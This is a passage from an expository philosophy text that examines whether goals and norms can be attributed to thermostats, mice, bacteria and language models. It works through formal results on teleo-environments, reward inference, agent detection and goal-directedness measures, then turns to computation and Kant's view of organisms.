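A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes in the system's actions and puts out sensor values, along with a signal that is either "success" or "nothing". The system receives the sensor values but not the signal, so it may never learn whether it has succeeded. The goal attributed to the system is to make success happen at least once. "Nothing" means only that success did not happen at that step, not that the system has failed.

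If π is a policy and ε is a teleo-environment, let S(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once when we connect the two. The policy is *optimal* for ε if no other policy π′ does better:

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′

When this holds, McGregor and colleagues count ε as a permissible attribution. ε describes the system's goal and what the system "believes" about its surroundings, which may be quite different from its actual surroundings.

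Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of zero there, so every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random. This attribution is trivial because it does not distinguish one system from another.

A stronger requirement is that there be a goal for which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one, which would let us work out the policy from the goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance.

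One half of the proof shows that a policy involving chance can't be uniquely optimal. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies. Flipping a coin to choose between two routes to work, for example, is a mixture of always taking one and always taking the other. The mixture's probability of success is a weighted average of those of the policies in it, so at least one of them must do at least as well as the mixture. The mixture therefore can't be the only optimal policy.

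For the other half, they construct a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. It sends out random sensor values and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step as long as every action so far has matched the policy. After the first deviation, it turns into the doom environment. A system that follows the policy has probability 1 − (1/4)ⁿ of having succeeded after *n* steps, which approaches 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before it succeeds, so its probability of success is below 1. The probability per step must be less than 1 because a system that was certain of having succeeded could then take any action without lowering its score.

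So unique optimality is not a mark of agency. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it is not uniquely optimal for any teleo-environment. If its developer makes it always choose the most likely word, it becomes uniquely optimal for at least one, but this change does not plausibly give the model norms that it lacked before.

### One thermostat, three goals

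A simple thermostat shows how different the permissible attributions can be. Its sensor reads either "cold" or "warm". The heater is off at the first step. After that, it is on if the latest reading was "cold" and off otherwise.

Suppose we attribute to it the goal of keeping the room comfortable. In the attributed environment, the room starts out warm, but it is so draughty that it is equally likely to be cold or warm at each later step, as the sensor correctly reports. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room too hot. At some point, somebody checks the room once. If the check hasn't happened yet, there is a one in ten chance of it at each step. Success means that the room is comfortable during the check. (If there were endless checks, even a bad heater would eventually pass one, and the framework counts a single success as enough.)

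Only the thermostat's policy is certain to succeed, because any other policy might be checked at a step where it acts differently. A heater with fused contacts, which runs all the time, fails if the check comes at the first step and has an even chance of success if it comes later, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

We can also attribute the goal of doing exactly what the thermostat does. This time the readings are random and carry no information about any room. Success has probability 3/4 at each step until the system breaks the rule for switching the heater. The thermostat never breaks the rule, so its overall probability of success is again 1. The fused heater breaks it at the first step, so it has only one chance and succeeds with probability 3/4.

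| Attributed goal | Success probability of the thermostat | Success probability of the fused heater | Is the thermostat uniquely optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room comfortable | 1 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Do exactly this | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| None achievable (doom) | 0 | 0 | No |

These attributions all fit every switch of the heater, but they differ on what counts as failure. If the sensor drifts and the room settles at 16 °C, the thermostat has failed to keep the room comfortable, but it has still followed its rule exactly for the readings it received. The fused heater is also deterministic, so it has its own "do exactly this" goal, which it always meets.

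### Updating as if success had not happened

Attributed beliefs should change sensibly as the system gets new information. In this framework they do, but in an unexpected way, which McGregor and colleagues illustrate with an example.

Suppose a system gains nothing from succeeding more than once. At the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. Its sensors can't tell the two apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, whereas in Y, action B would bring a first. Choosing A gives an overall success probability of 0.9, and choosing B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The system should therefore act as if it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian updating gives a 90% probability to X.

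McGregor and colleagues call the resulting rule *value-laden filtering*. Suppose a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, and the system then takes action *a* and receives sensor value *s*. The rest of the policy is optimal for the environment we get by updating on *a*, *s* and the signal "nothing". We include "nothing" even though the system cannot see the signal, and even if success occurred.

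Another example from McGregor and colleagues shows what goes wrong without this extra condition. Always choosing 0 has a 3/4 chance of success at each step, but after the first success the environment starts to require 1 every time. Always choosing 0 is the optimal policy. An ordinary update after one step gives a 3/4 probability that the environment now requires 1. Always choosing 0 then appears to have a success probability of 13/16, compared with 15/16 for always choosing 1, so we would wrongly conclude that an optimal system had stopped being rational.

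We can keep ordinary updating by attributing an altered environment in which success can occur only once. This changes no policy's chance of success. The beliefs we attribute therefore depend on how we describe the goal. An outside observer who only wanted to know where the system was would assign 90% probability to X. The system acts as if that probability were zero, but it need not be mistaken about where it is, because the attributed "belief" also reflects what matters for its goal.

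### Limited memory and the missing ranking

Real systems have limited memory, so they may not be optimal overall but still be the best of their kind. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class. They prove that value-laden filtering still works if the class is closed under splicing. A class is closed under splicing if, for any two policies in it, it also contains the policy that follows the first until a particular sequence of events occurs and then switches to the second.

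Policies with limited memory don't generally meet this condition. In the paper's version of a well-known puzzle, a driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to leave at the second one but cannot remember whether an exit has already gone by. If the driver continues with probability *q* at every exit, the probability of success is *q*(1 − *q*). The uniquely optimal policy without memory is therefore random, with *q* = 1/2, and succeeds a quarter of the time. But once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action for the updated goal is to leave at the next one, and the driver still does so with probability only 1/2. The state attributed to the driver therefore no longer fits after one step. McGregor and colleagues construct a similar failure for systems with several memory states, so the problem isn't limited to policies without memory.

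McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework gives no way to rank permissible attributions. The goals "keep the room comfortable" and "do exactly this" are equally permissible for the thermostat, although the second would hardly ever be a useful explanation. Dennett's view relies on the intentional stance working better for some systems than others, and the framework has no counterpart to this. They suspect that the solution involves limits on what a system can compute. The framework also provides no way to distinguish between believing that a jar contains seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both beliefs describe the same situation.

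### Inferring reward from behaviour

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of the same problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes somebody's behaviour and tries to infer the reward that the behaviour maximises. Researchers usually assume that they know the environment, so they only have to infer the reward. Even then, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as the doom environment does, because every policy earns the same reward and is therefore optimal.

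Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove other kinds. But when we do not know how rational the agent is, another kind remains however much we observe, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

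One model describes a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that always produces π, whatever the reward is, proves this. The behaviour of a chess program that wins most of its games is therefore consistent with the goal of winning, pursued well, or the goal of losing, pursued very badly.

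We might hope to rule out such perverse readings because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. They then consider three degenerate ways to account for a policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
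- The person gets a *penalty* of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three accounts are nearly as simple as the simplest possible account. Suppose the simplest account of the chess program is that it looks ahead for a win. We can add a short instruction that runs this account to find the move it gives, then defines a reward for making that move. The resulting degenerate account is longer than the sensible one only by the length of this instruction. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether somebody wants something or wants its opposite.

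The result assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short, since someone could always design a language that favours the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account of human behaviour we would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify exactly how strong each of our many biases is. Their evidence includes disagreements between cultures about what is rational.

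They conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. This also limits what Dennett's compression test can show. A short description can show that a chess program's moves follow a pattern, but the same pattern can be described almost as briefly in terms of opposite goals. An interpretivist can reply that we should reject accounts that work only by containing another account. This rule is sensible, but it adds a criterion besides simplicity, and it does not obviously decide between a reward and its reverse.

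### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do offer a way to compare interpretations. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues more or less rationally. Each description predicts the system's behaviour with some probability. Let M_d be the average of these probabilities over all the devices under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average for agents. If being an agent and being a device are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is

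M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In the paper's examples, a falling stone counts as a device under this test, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, since "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so the test strongly favors treating the network as an agent even though it is entirely reactive.

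Orseau and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated grid in which a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ rules, or nearly 300 trillion. The agent may occasionally deviate from its goal, and the device from its rule. The test favoured the agent description for some of the triangle's behaviours and the device description for others. It could still recognise an agent that switched balloons, if the switches were rare.

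The verdict depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line across empty cells, each the only best move towards the red balloon, and the path fits the other balloons badly. By the paper's formulas, this path has a probability of 1/286 under the devices and 1/11 under the red goal. Since the red goal is one of four equally weighted goals, M_g is about 1/44, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87%. If the observer had started with 100 possible goals instead of four, M_g for the same path would be only about 1/1,100, and the probability that the triangle is an agent would fall to about a fifth.

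More evidence often makes such starting assumptions less important, but it may not remove their influence. If devices can be any computer programs, one of those programs can compute what a given agent would do. Describing the agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch it. This limits how strongly the test can ever favour agency. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because the test doesn't penalise the time agents spend planning. They suggest compensating by making goals less probable at the outset.

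McGregor and colleagues think that their theorem calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle, since every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for something. But the test can give long descriptions low weight. A "do exactly this" goal must specify the whole policy, so it has no advantage over describing the system as a device. Although the theorem shows which attributions are possible, an observer can still use the test to work out which are probable. The result depends on the observer's starting assumptions, so those assumptions need a defence.

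### What non-uniqueness shows about norms

These theorems show that certain facts are compatible with more than one goal, just as a footprint may fit many shoes even though only one of them made it. An attributional theorist might argue that, because many goals fit any system equally well, there is no fact about which goal it really has until somebody interprets it. That would follow only if the facts considered in the theorems were all the facts there are.

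The theorem of McGregor and colleagues and the results of Armstrong and Mindermann concern a system's policy. Virgo and colleagues also take its internal dynamics into account and still find several interpretations, so looking inside a system doesn't guarantee a single interpretation. None of these results covers how the system came to exist, what keeps it in existence or how others treat it. In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a designer's intentions or natural selection could single out one interpretation.

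The system's actual surroundings might also help. According to Biehl and Virgo, work on the free energy principle, a theory of how brains and other systems maintain themselves, derives a system's model of the world from its real environment. This eliminates many rival interpretations, but the model then cannot differ from that environment, which leaves less room for the system to be mistaken.

We can rule out some attributions by requiring that a system be able to fail by its own norms. If we infer a thermostat's goal from everything it would ever do, including its breakdowns, then it can't fail at that goal, so the goal is no more a norm for the thermostat than the laws of nature are for planets. But this requirement still leaves too many candidates. Keeping the householder comfortable and keeping the pipes from freezing without wasting fuel could both require the same switching, and a thermostat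 could fail at either.

The results also apply to people. If a person's behaviour were deterministic, it would be uniquely optimal for a "do exactly this" goal, and a perverse planner could produce it from any reward. Anyone who thinks people have norms independently of interpretation must therefore accept that something besides behaviour helps to fix those norms. The same could then be true of bacteria or machines. An attributional theorist can instead accept that people's norms also depend on interpretation, but needs some further reason to prefer this conclusion, because the mathematics is compatible with both.

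Attributional theorists also need a way to choose among the permissible attributions. Otherwise, every deterministic system will be perfectly rational by some standard, and attributions of error will have no force. Their best option is to test whether an attribution predicts anything we did not already know. Attributing beliefs and goals to Dennett's lectern fails this test. So does attributing the goal "do exactly this", because nobody can state that goal in full without already knowing the whole policy.

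## Whether every test for agency depends on the observer's choices

Choosing between possible goals is only one of the decisions an observer makes when testing a system for agency. According to Abel and colleagues, four such choices make up the frame on which every verdict about agency depends. They start from the 2009 definition, but treat having a goal and adapting to circumstances as separate conditions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

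1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. Its boundary depends on where the observer draws the line between the system and its surroundings.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer uses.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on which goals the observer counts as meaningful.
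5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts as adaptation.
6. All these choices are arbitrary.
7. So whether the system has agency depends on arbitrary choices.

Besides Bohr's stick, they illustrate the choice of boundary with a learning program that processes its inputs through a neural network. We could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers as part of the environment. Where we draw the boundary can change facts about the agent, such as which policy is best for it.

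To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The energy for the wall's fall came from the ball, even though someone could describe falling as the wall's action. A model that leaves out the ball would hide how the wall differs from the bird.

An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a fixed policy is adaptive depends on what counts as adapting. A chess program that never learns adapts if responding differently to different moves is enough, but not if adapting means changing the rule by which it responds.

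The premises support a weaker conclusion than the one Abel and colleagues draw. They show that many systems meet at least one of the conditions for agency in one frame but not in another. It doesn't follow that whether these systems are agents also depends on the frame. A rock may fail to adapt in every reasonable frame, wherever we draw its boundary. Or a system might have a goal only in frames in which it fails to adapt, so that it isn't an agent in any frame. Judging whether a system is an agent therefore always requires a frame, but for some systems the answer may be the same in every frame.

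### A causal test for agents

The premise about causal variables comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

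0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its probability of getting the cheese is only 0.3. But left becomes the better choice if an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side. A mouse that learns about the change and switches direction passes the test for agency.

A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means by stopping the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. Real mice do not respond optimally to every change.

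An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces, which no longer changes once training ends.

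Language models are harder to classify. A trained model may stop using a command after somebody tells it that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. Its behaviour has then adapted to a change in what its actions do. But if a policy is a complete rule for responding to any sequence of inputs, the model has followed the same policy throughout. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on what the tester means by a change of policy, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

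The results also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a workshop then builds. Three modellers who include different variables get different results:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
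| Thermometer, correctness of readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are consistent because the thermometer variable covers different things in the two models. When the model includes the blueprint, the variable covers only how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, but without the blueprint it covers everything that led to the instrument, including the designer's choice.

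Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed a model the observer chooses. Some learning programs have one part that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

### From "relative" to "arbitrary"

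As the earlier example of the train showed, velocity is relative to a frame without being arbitrary. Physics also has rules for converting between frames. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train that is moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's speed relative to the track is 105 km/h. Some facts are also the same in both frames, such as how fast two passengers are approaching each other. (At everyday speeds, the corrections from relativity are negligible.)

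Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim, so they have no general rules for converting between frames. Kenton and colleagues offer a partial rule. When a modeller removes a variable from a causal model, any influence that ran through it becomes a direct influence between the remaining variables. They work through one example and leave the general theory for later. The rule works in only one direction, because nobody can recover a removed variable from a model that omits it.

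*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a physical example that comes closer to the case of velocity. Samengo holds that a system pursues a goal when many possible starting states lead to a few final ones, so its entropy falls. In the example, a gas fills two chambers joined by a small door, and a "demon" opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, so it appears to have the goal of shrinking. But if we treat the gas and the demon as one system, that system has no such goal, because the demon's memory records where each molecule started and the total entropy stays constant.

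The two descriptions are consistent. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to start in either chamber, specifying where they all started takes 100 bits. The gas loses these 100 bits, and the demon's memory gains them. Samengo compares observers to tailors who cut agents out of the world, but adds that the tree of life grows whether or not anybody interprets it. Once an observer has chosen a boundary, the physics determines whether entropy falls inside it.

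Choosing a boundary determines which system we are asking about. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, and whether each is an agent may have a definite answer. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries may differ from the other choices in this way, but say that their argument does not depend on boundaries alone.

Choosing what counts as adaptation is like choosing how high a hill must be to count as a mountain. Two people can disagree about that and still agree about the height of every hill. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a chess program adapts may agree about everything it would do, in which case they only mean different things by "adapt".

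The choice of goal is a more serious problem, because two observers may agree about everything a thermostat does but disagree about whether it has failed, and we have no rule for converting one verdict into the other. So frame-dependence threatens norms more than it threatens the other conditions. But the fact that there are several candidate goals does not show that the choice is arbitrary, because one may be better than the others. To show that it is arbitrary, Abel and colleagues would have to rule out every principle for choosing between them, including predictive usefulness, which they mention as a possibility.

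### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's test of usefulness by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we suppose it has a certain goal than if we guess at random.

They represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that a system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a range of hypothetical agents, from hopeless to perfectly competent, with as few other assumptions as possible. The system's score is the highest value, over all these hypothetical policies π′, of the average of

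log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the action the system takes in it, and *n* is the number of available actions. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The hypothetical mouse that best predicts its choices also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability of those predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

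The thermostat shows how much depends on what the observer records. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and that heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room too hot. This table gives the highest score that each device can get for any goal concerning the recorded variables:

| What the observer records | Working thermostat | Heater that is always on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the room ends up comfortable | 0.69 | 0 |
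| Whether it ends up too cold, comfortable or too hot | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The sensor reading and what the heater does | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the observer records only comfort, the constant heater does no better than chance. If the observer also distinguishes "too cold" from "too hot", the heater behaves exactly as if it wanted as much warmth as possible. If the observer records the device's inputs and actions, every deterministic device gets the maximum score, because the possible goals now include doing exactly what that device does.

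MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. They recommend excluding a system's own actions from its possible goals. This removes the problem in the last row but not the one in the row above it. They treat the score as the evidence that one set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the measure would count any system as pursuing whatever is beyond its influence. In one example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Since nothing it does can get it any cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and the mouse would count as pursuing cheese.

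MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but zero is still the lowest score on the scale, and it is the right one if the scale measures evidence. A mouse in an empty maze may well want cheese, but its behaviour gives no evidence of that until someone puts cheese in the maze.

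In another of their examples, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If both directions have the same utility, the definition again gives a score of zero, because all the hypothetical agents choose at random. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this depends on how we model the situation. If the observer also records the direction from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of entering from that side.

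The objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or to stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by offering it cream cheese or feeding it first, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. Still, some of the remaining vagueness may belong to the goal itself. A tennis player may want to win without caring by how much, and that desire is still real, not just something spectators attribute to the player.

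### Looking for goals inside a system

If behaviour leaves too many possibilities open, we might look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) begin by comparing two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a *reward function* at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first.

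Calculating these probabilities directly would be impractical, so the researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of policies of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio of the two probabilities is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a *p* of 80% gives a ratio of 4. A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, which depend on only a few states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

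In simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue to whether a policy came from a reward function was how often it chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies from reward functions did so less often.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each sequence, and others from only one random token, which Xu and Rivera treat as analogous to a sparse reward. They trained a classifier to tell these copies apart by their internal activity. On models trained on a different set of problems, the classifier rated those that learned from one token per sequence highest, those that learned from ten lower, and those that learned from every token lowest.

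The classifier therefore generalized to new data, but it detected how sparse the training signal had been. Sparseness is a sign of goal-directedness only if sparse training makes a model more goal-directed, and the experiment includes no independent test of whether the one-token models pursued goals more than the others did.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that internal measures have problems too, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to other classifiers, which identified each network's task no better than chance. But a network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so the classifiers' failure does not show that the networks had nothing inside them that distinguished the tasks. Xu and Rivera had an easier problem because their models were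 all variants of one original and they examined the models' activity instead of their weights.

Another objection is that goals may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow, and this is a search for cheese only because of the mouse's environment. This counts against inferring goals from internal states alone, but not against structural accounts that include a system's history or surroundings.

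Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a measurement reveals only how a system relates to the framework used to study it. But that relation can be objective, because once an observer has chosen the variables and the possible goals, how well those goals predict the system's behavior does not depend on the observer. The measures still give no reason to regard the best-predicting goal as the system's own.

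### Systems that draw their own distinctions

A structural theorist may reply that some systems choose their own variables, so an observer only has to find them. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) develop this reply in *Agency at the Interface* using *coarse-graining*, which means replacing many small details with a few summary variables. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature instead of by the motion of every molecule.

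On their account, a bacterium does its own coarse-graining. Its signalling network condenses many molecular events into the level of one signalling molecule, CheY-P, and this level influences how its flagella move. They call the influence of such summary variables on the parts "downward causation", but they do not suggest it involves new physical forces.

Horibe and Suzuki distinguish two kinds of *predictive gap*. The internal gap is the difference between the state that a system's organisation anticipates and the state that results. For example, when the temperature rises, *E. coli* suppresses genes for respiration, which prepares it for a fall in oxygen. If oxygen doesn't fall, the preparation is a mistake, whether or not anybody notices. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. Horibe and Suzuki count a system as an agent if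 it generates and maintains these gaps itself.

They classify a stone, a steam engine's governor and a language model as non-agents, a bacterium as a minimal agent and humans as agents to the highest degree. They grant that language models compress information into internal variables that affect what the models do next, but exclude them because designers and training data set the models' objectives. So the origin of the system's organisation decides this case, not whether the system draws its own distinctions.

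The verdict on the governor is also questionable. A governor has spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up and gradually close the steam valve. Horibe and Suzuki say that it compresses no information because the arms and the valve are physically connected. But the angle of the arms summarises the engine's speed and reflects almost nothing else about the engine. The bacterium's signalling network also consists of physical connections, so the same reason would apply to it.

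The evidence that bacteria can reorganise themselves depends on whether the observer treats the individual bacterium or its lineage as the system. When experimenters reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved a weaker link between its responses to the two. This happened over generations, so the lineage changed rather than an individual bacterium.

Horibe and Suzuki concede that observers must discover a system's variables and that their own measures are external evaluations. The first concession does little to show that agency depends on the observer, since things can exist before anybody discovers them. A biologist chooses which variables to test, but whether a variable passes depends on the cell. The biologist can check whether the level of CheY-P is a real variable for the cell by changing it and seeing whether the flagella respond. The biologist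 could also invent a variable by adding the CheY-P level to the cell's length, but nothing in the cell would respond to this sum as such.

Too many systems would pass a test based on whether a system draws its own distinctions. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends according to the average motion of many molecules, and the bending operates a switch. The thermostat therefore draws its own distinction between cold and warm, but we need not suppose that it has its own norms.

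Ohmura and colleagues set a higher standard. Of the four levels of agency that they distinguish, the most demanding is the one at which a system determines its own acts. They argue that this requires laws at a higher level that the laws of the lower level do not determine. It is hard to see how there could be any. If the higher-level state *X* depends entirely on the lower-level state *x*, so that X = b(x), we can rewrite any law that mentions both in terms of *x* alone:

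x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t)) = p(x(t), b(x(t)))

*X* then does no work of its own. Their solution is to add a sequence of symbols, *c*, which specifies an equation that the system should satisfy. For instance, *X* and *Y* might be two neural networks, and *c* might require that applying them in either order give the same result, XY = YX. The difference between the two sides is an error, ε, which feedback reduces by adjusting the networks' connections. Leaving out some external influences, the system then follows two laws:

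x(t+1) = p(x(t), ε(t))  
c(T+1) = P(c(T), w(T))

The error depends on both *x* and *c*, and *w* stands for other factors that affect *c*. Changing *c* alters what the system corrects for without directly changing the networks. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law *P* with the "I" that initiates an act.

*c* works as a norm that governs the system because it triggers corrections and a different *c* would lead to different behaviour. But the modeller still chooses the levels. Ohmura and colleagues want their model to obey physics, so something physical must store *c*. If this memory counts as part of the lower level, a single set of laws covers *x* and *c* together. The model has two sets of laws only because the modeller put the memory outside the lower level. Changing the memory would still change the corrections on either description.

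A programmable thermostat has a similar arrangement. A stored schedule changes its setting at night, and feedback reduces the error. Ohmura and colleagues might answer that a temperature setting relies on a scale that people devised, whereas their equations compare parts of the system with one another. It isn't obvious why this would make the standard more the system's own. They admit that it is not fully clear how a system would determine "meaningful" goals, or how researchers could intervene on the higher level in a real brain.

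### Whether computation depends on an observer

Philosophers often describe what happens inside a machine as computation, such as a chess program's search for a winning line. If a system performs computations only relative to an observer, then any norms that rest on them are also relative to an observer. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over the same period, a rock goes through four different physical states, because its molecules keep moving. If we label the first and third states A and the second and fourth B, the rock has run the program. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by the same standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

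Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels describe only what actually happened. A system runs a program only if it *would* also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received other inputs. A chess program would have made a different move if you had moved your bishop, but Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done in other cases.

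Chalmers found that this requirement was still too easy to meet for programs without inputs, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached could satisfy it. So he also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. A chess program, for example, stores the position of each piece separately and can change one without changing the rest. Hardly any rocks or walls have the structure to meet this stricter requirement. Chalmers accepts that every object performs some computations and that many perform several, but holds that which ones they perform is an objective matter.

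Searle granted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but thought a deeper problem remained. Physics describes voltages, but somebody has to decide whether a voltage stands for a 1 or a 0. For example, a circuit's output might be high only when both inputs are high. If "high" means 1, the circuit computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, but if "high" means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

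This leftover freedom is fairly harmless, because swapping the labels converts one description into the other. The same outputs also count as errors under both descriptions, such as a high output when only one input is high. But when that happens, a third observer could say that the circuit is now correctly computing some other function. The circuit's causal structure can determine which functions it computes, apart from the choice of labels, without determining which function it *ought* to compute.

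## Norms that come from keeping oneself going

Some structural theorists argue that what an organism does can succeed or fail whether or not anyone is observing it, since organisms exist only because of what they do. A bacterium that malfunctions badly enough dies, whereas a circuit that gives the wrong output continues to exist, and somebody has to specify what it should have computed.

### From Kant to autopoiesis

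Immanuel Kant set out a version of this idea in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He called organisms natural purposes, because each is "both cause and effect of itself" and its parts exist through one another and for the sake of one another. A tree, for example, makes its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant contrasted organisms with watches, in which one wheel moves another but does not make it, and which do not mend themselves when broken.

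According to Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, Kant held that human minds cannot make sense of organisms such as trees without treating them as purposive. He took this to show how we have to judge organisms, not how they came about or that they really have purposes. He thought biologists should look for mechanical explanations as far as they can, though he doubted that any future Newton would explain even a blade of grass that way. Kant's position is stricter than Dennett's in one respect, because he thought we have to treat organisms as purposive, whereas nobody has to take the intentional stance towards a chess program.

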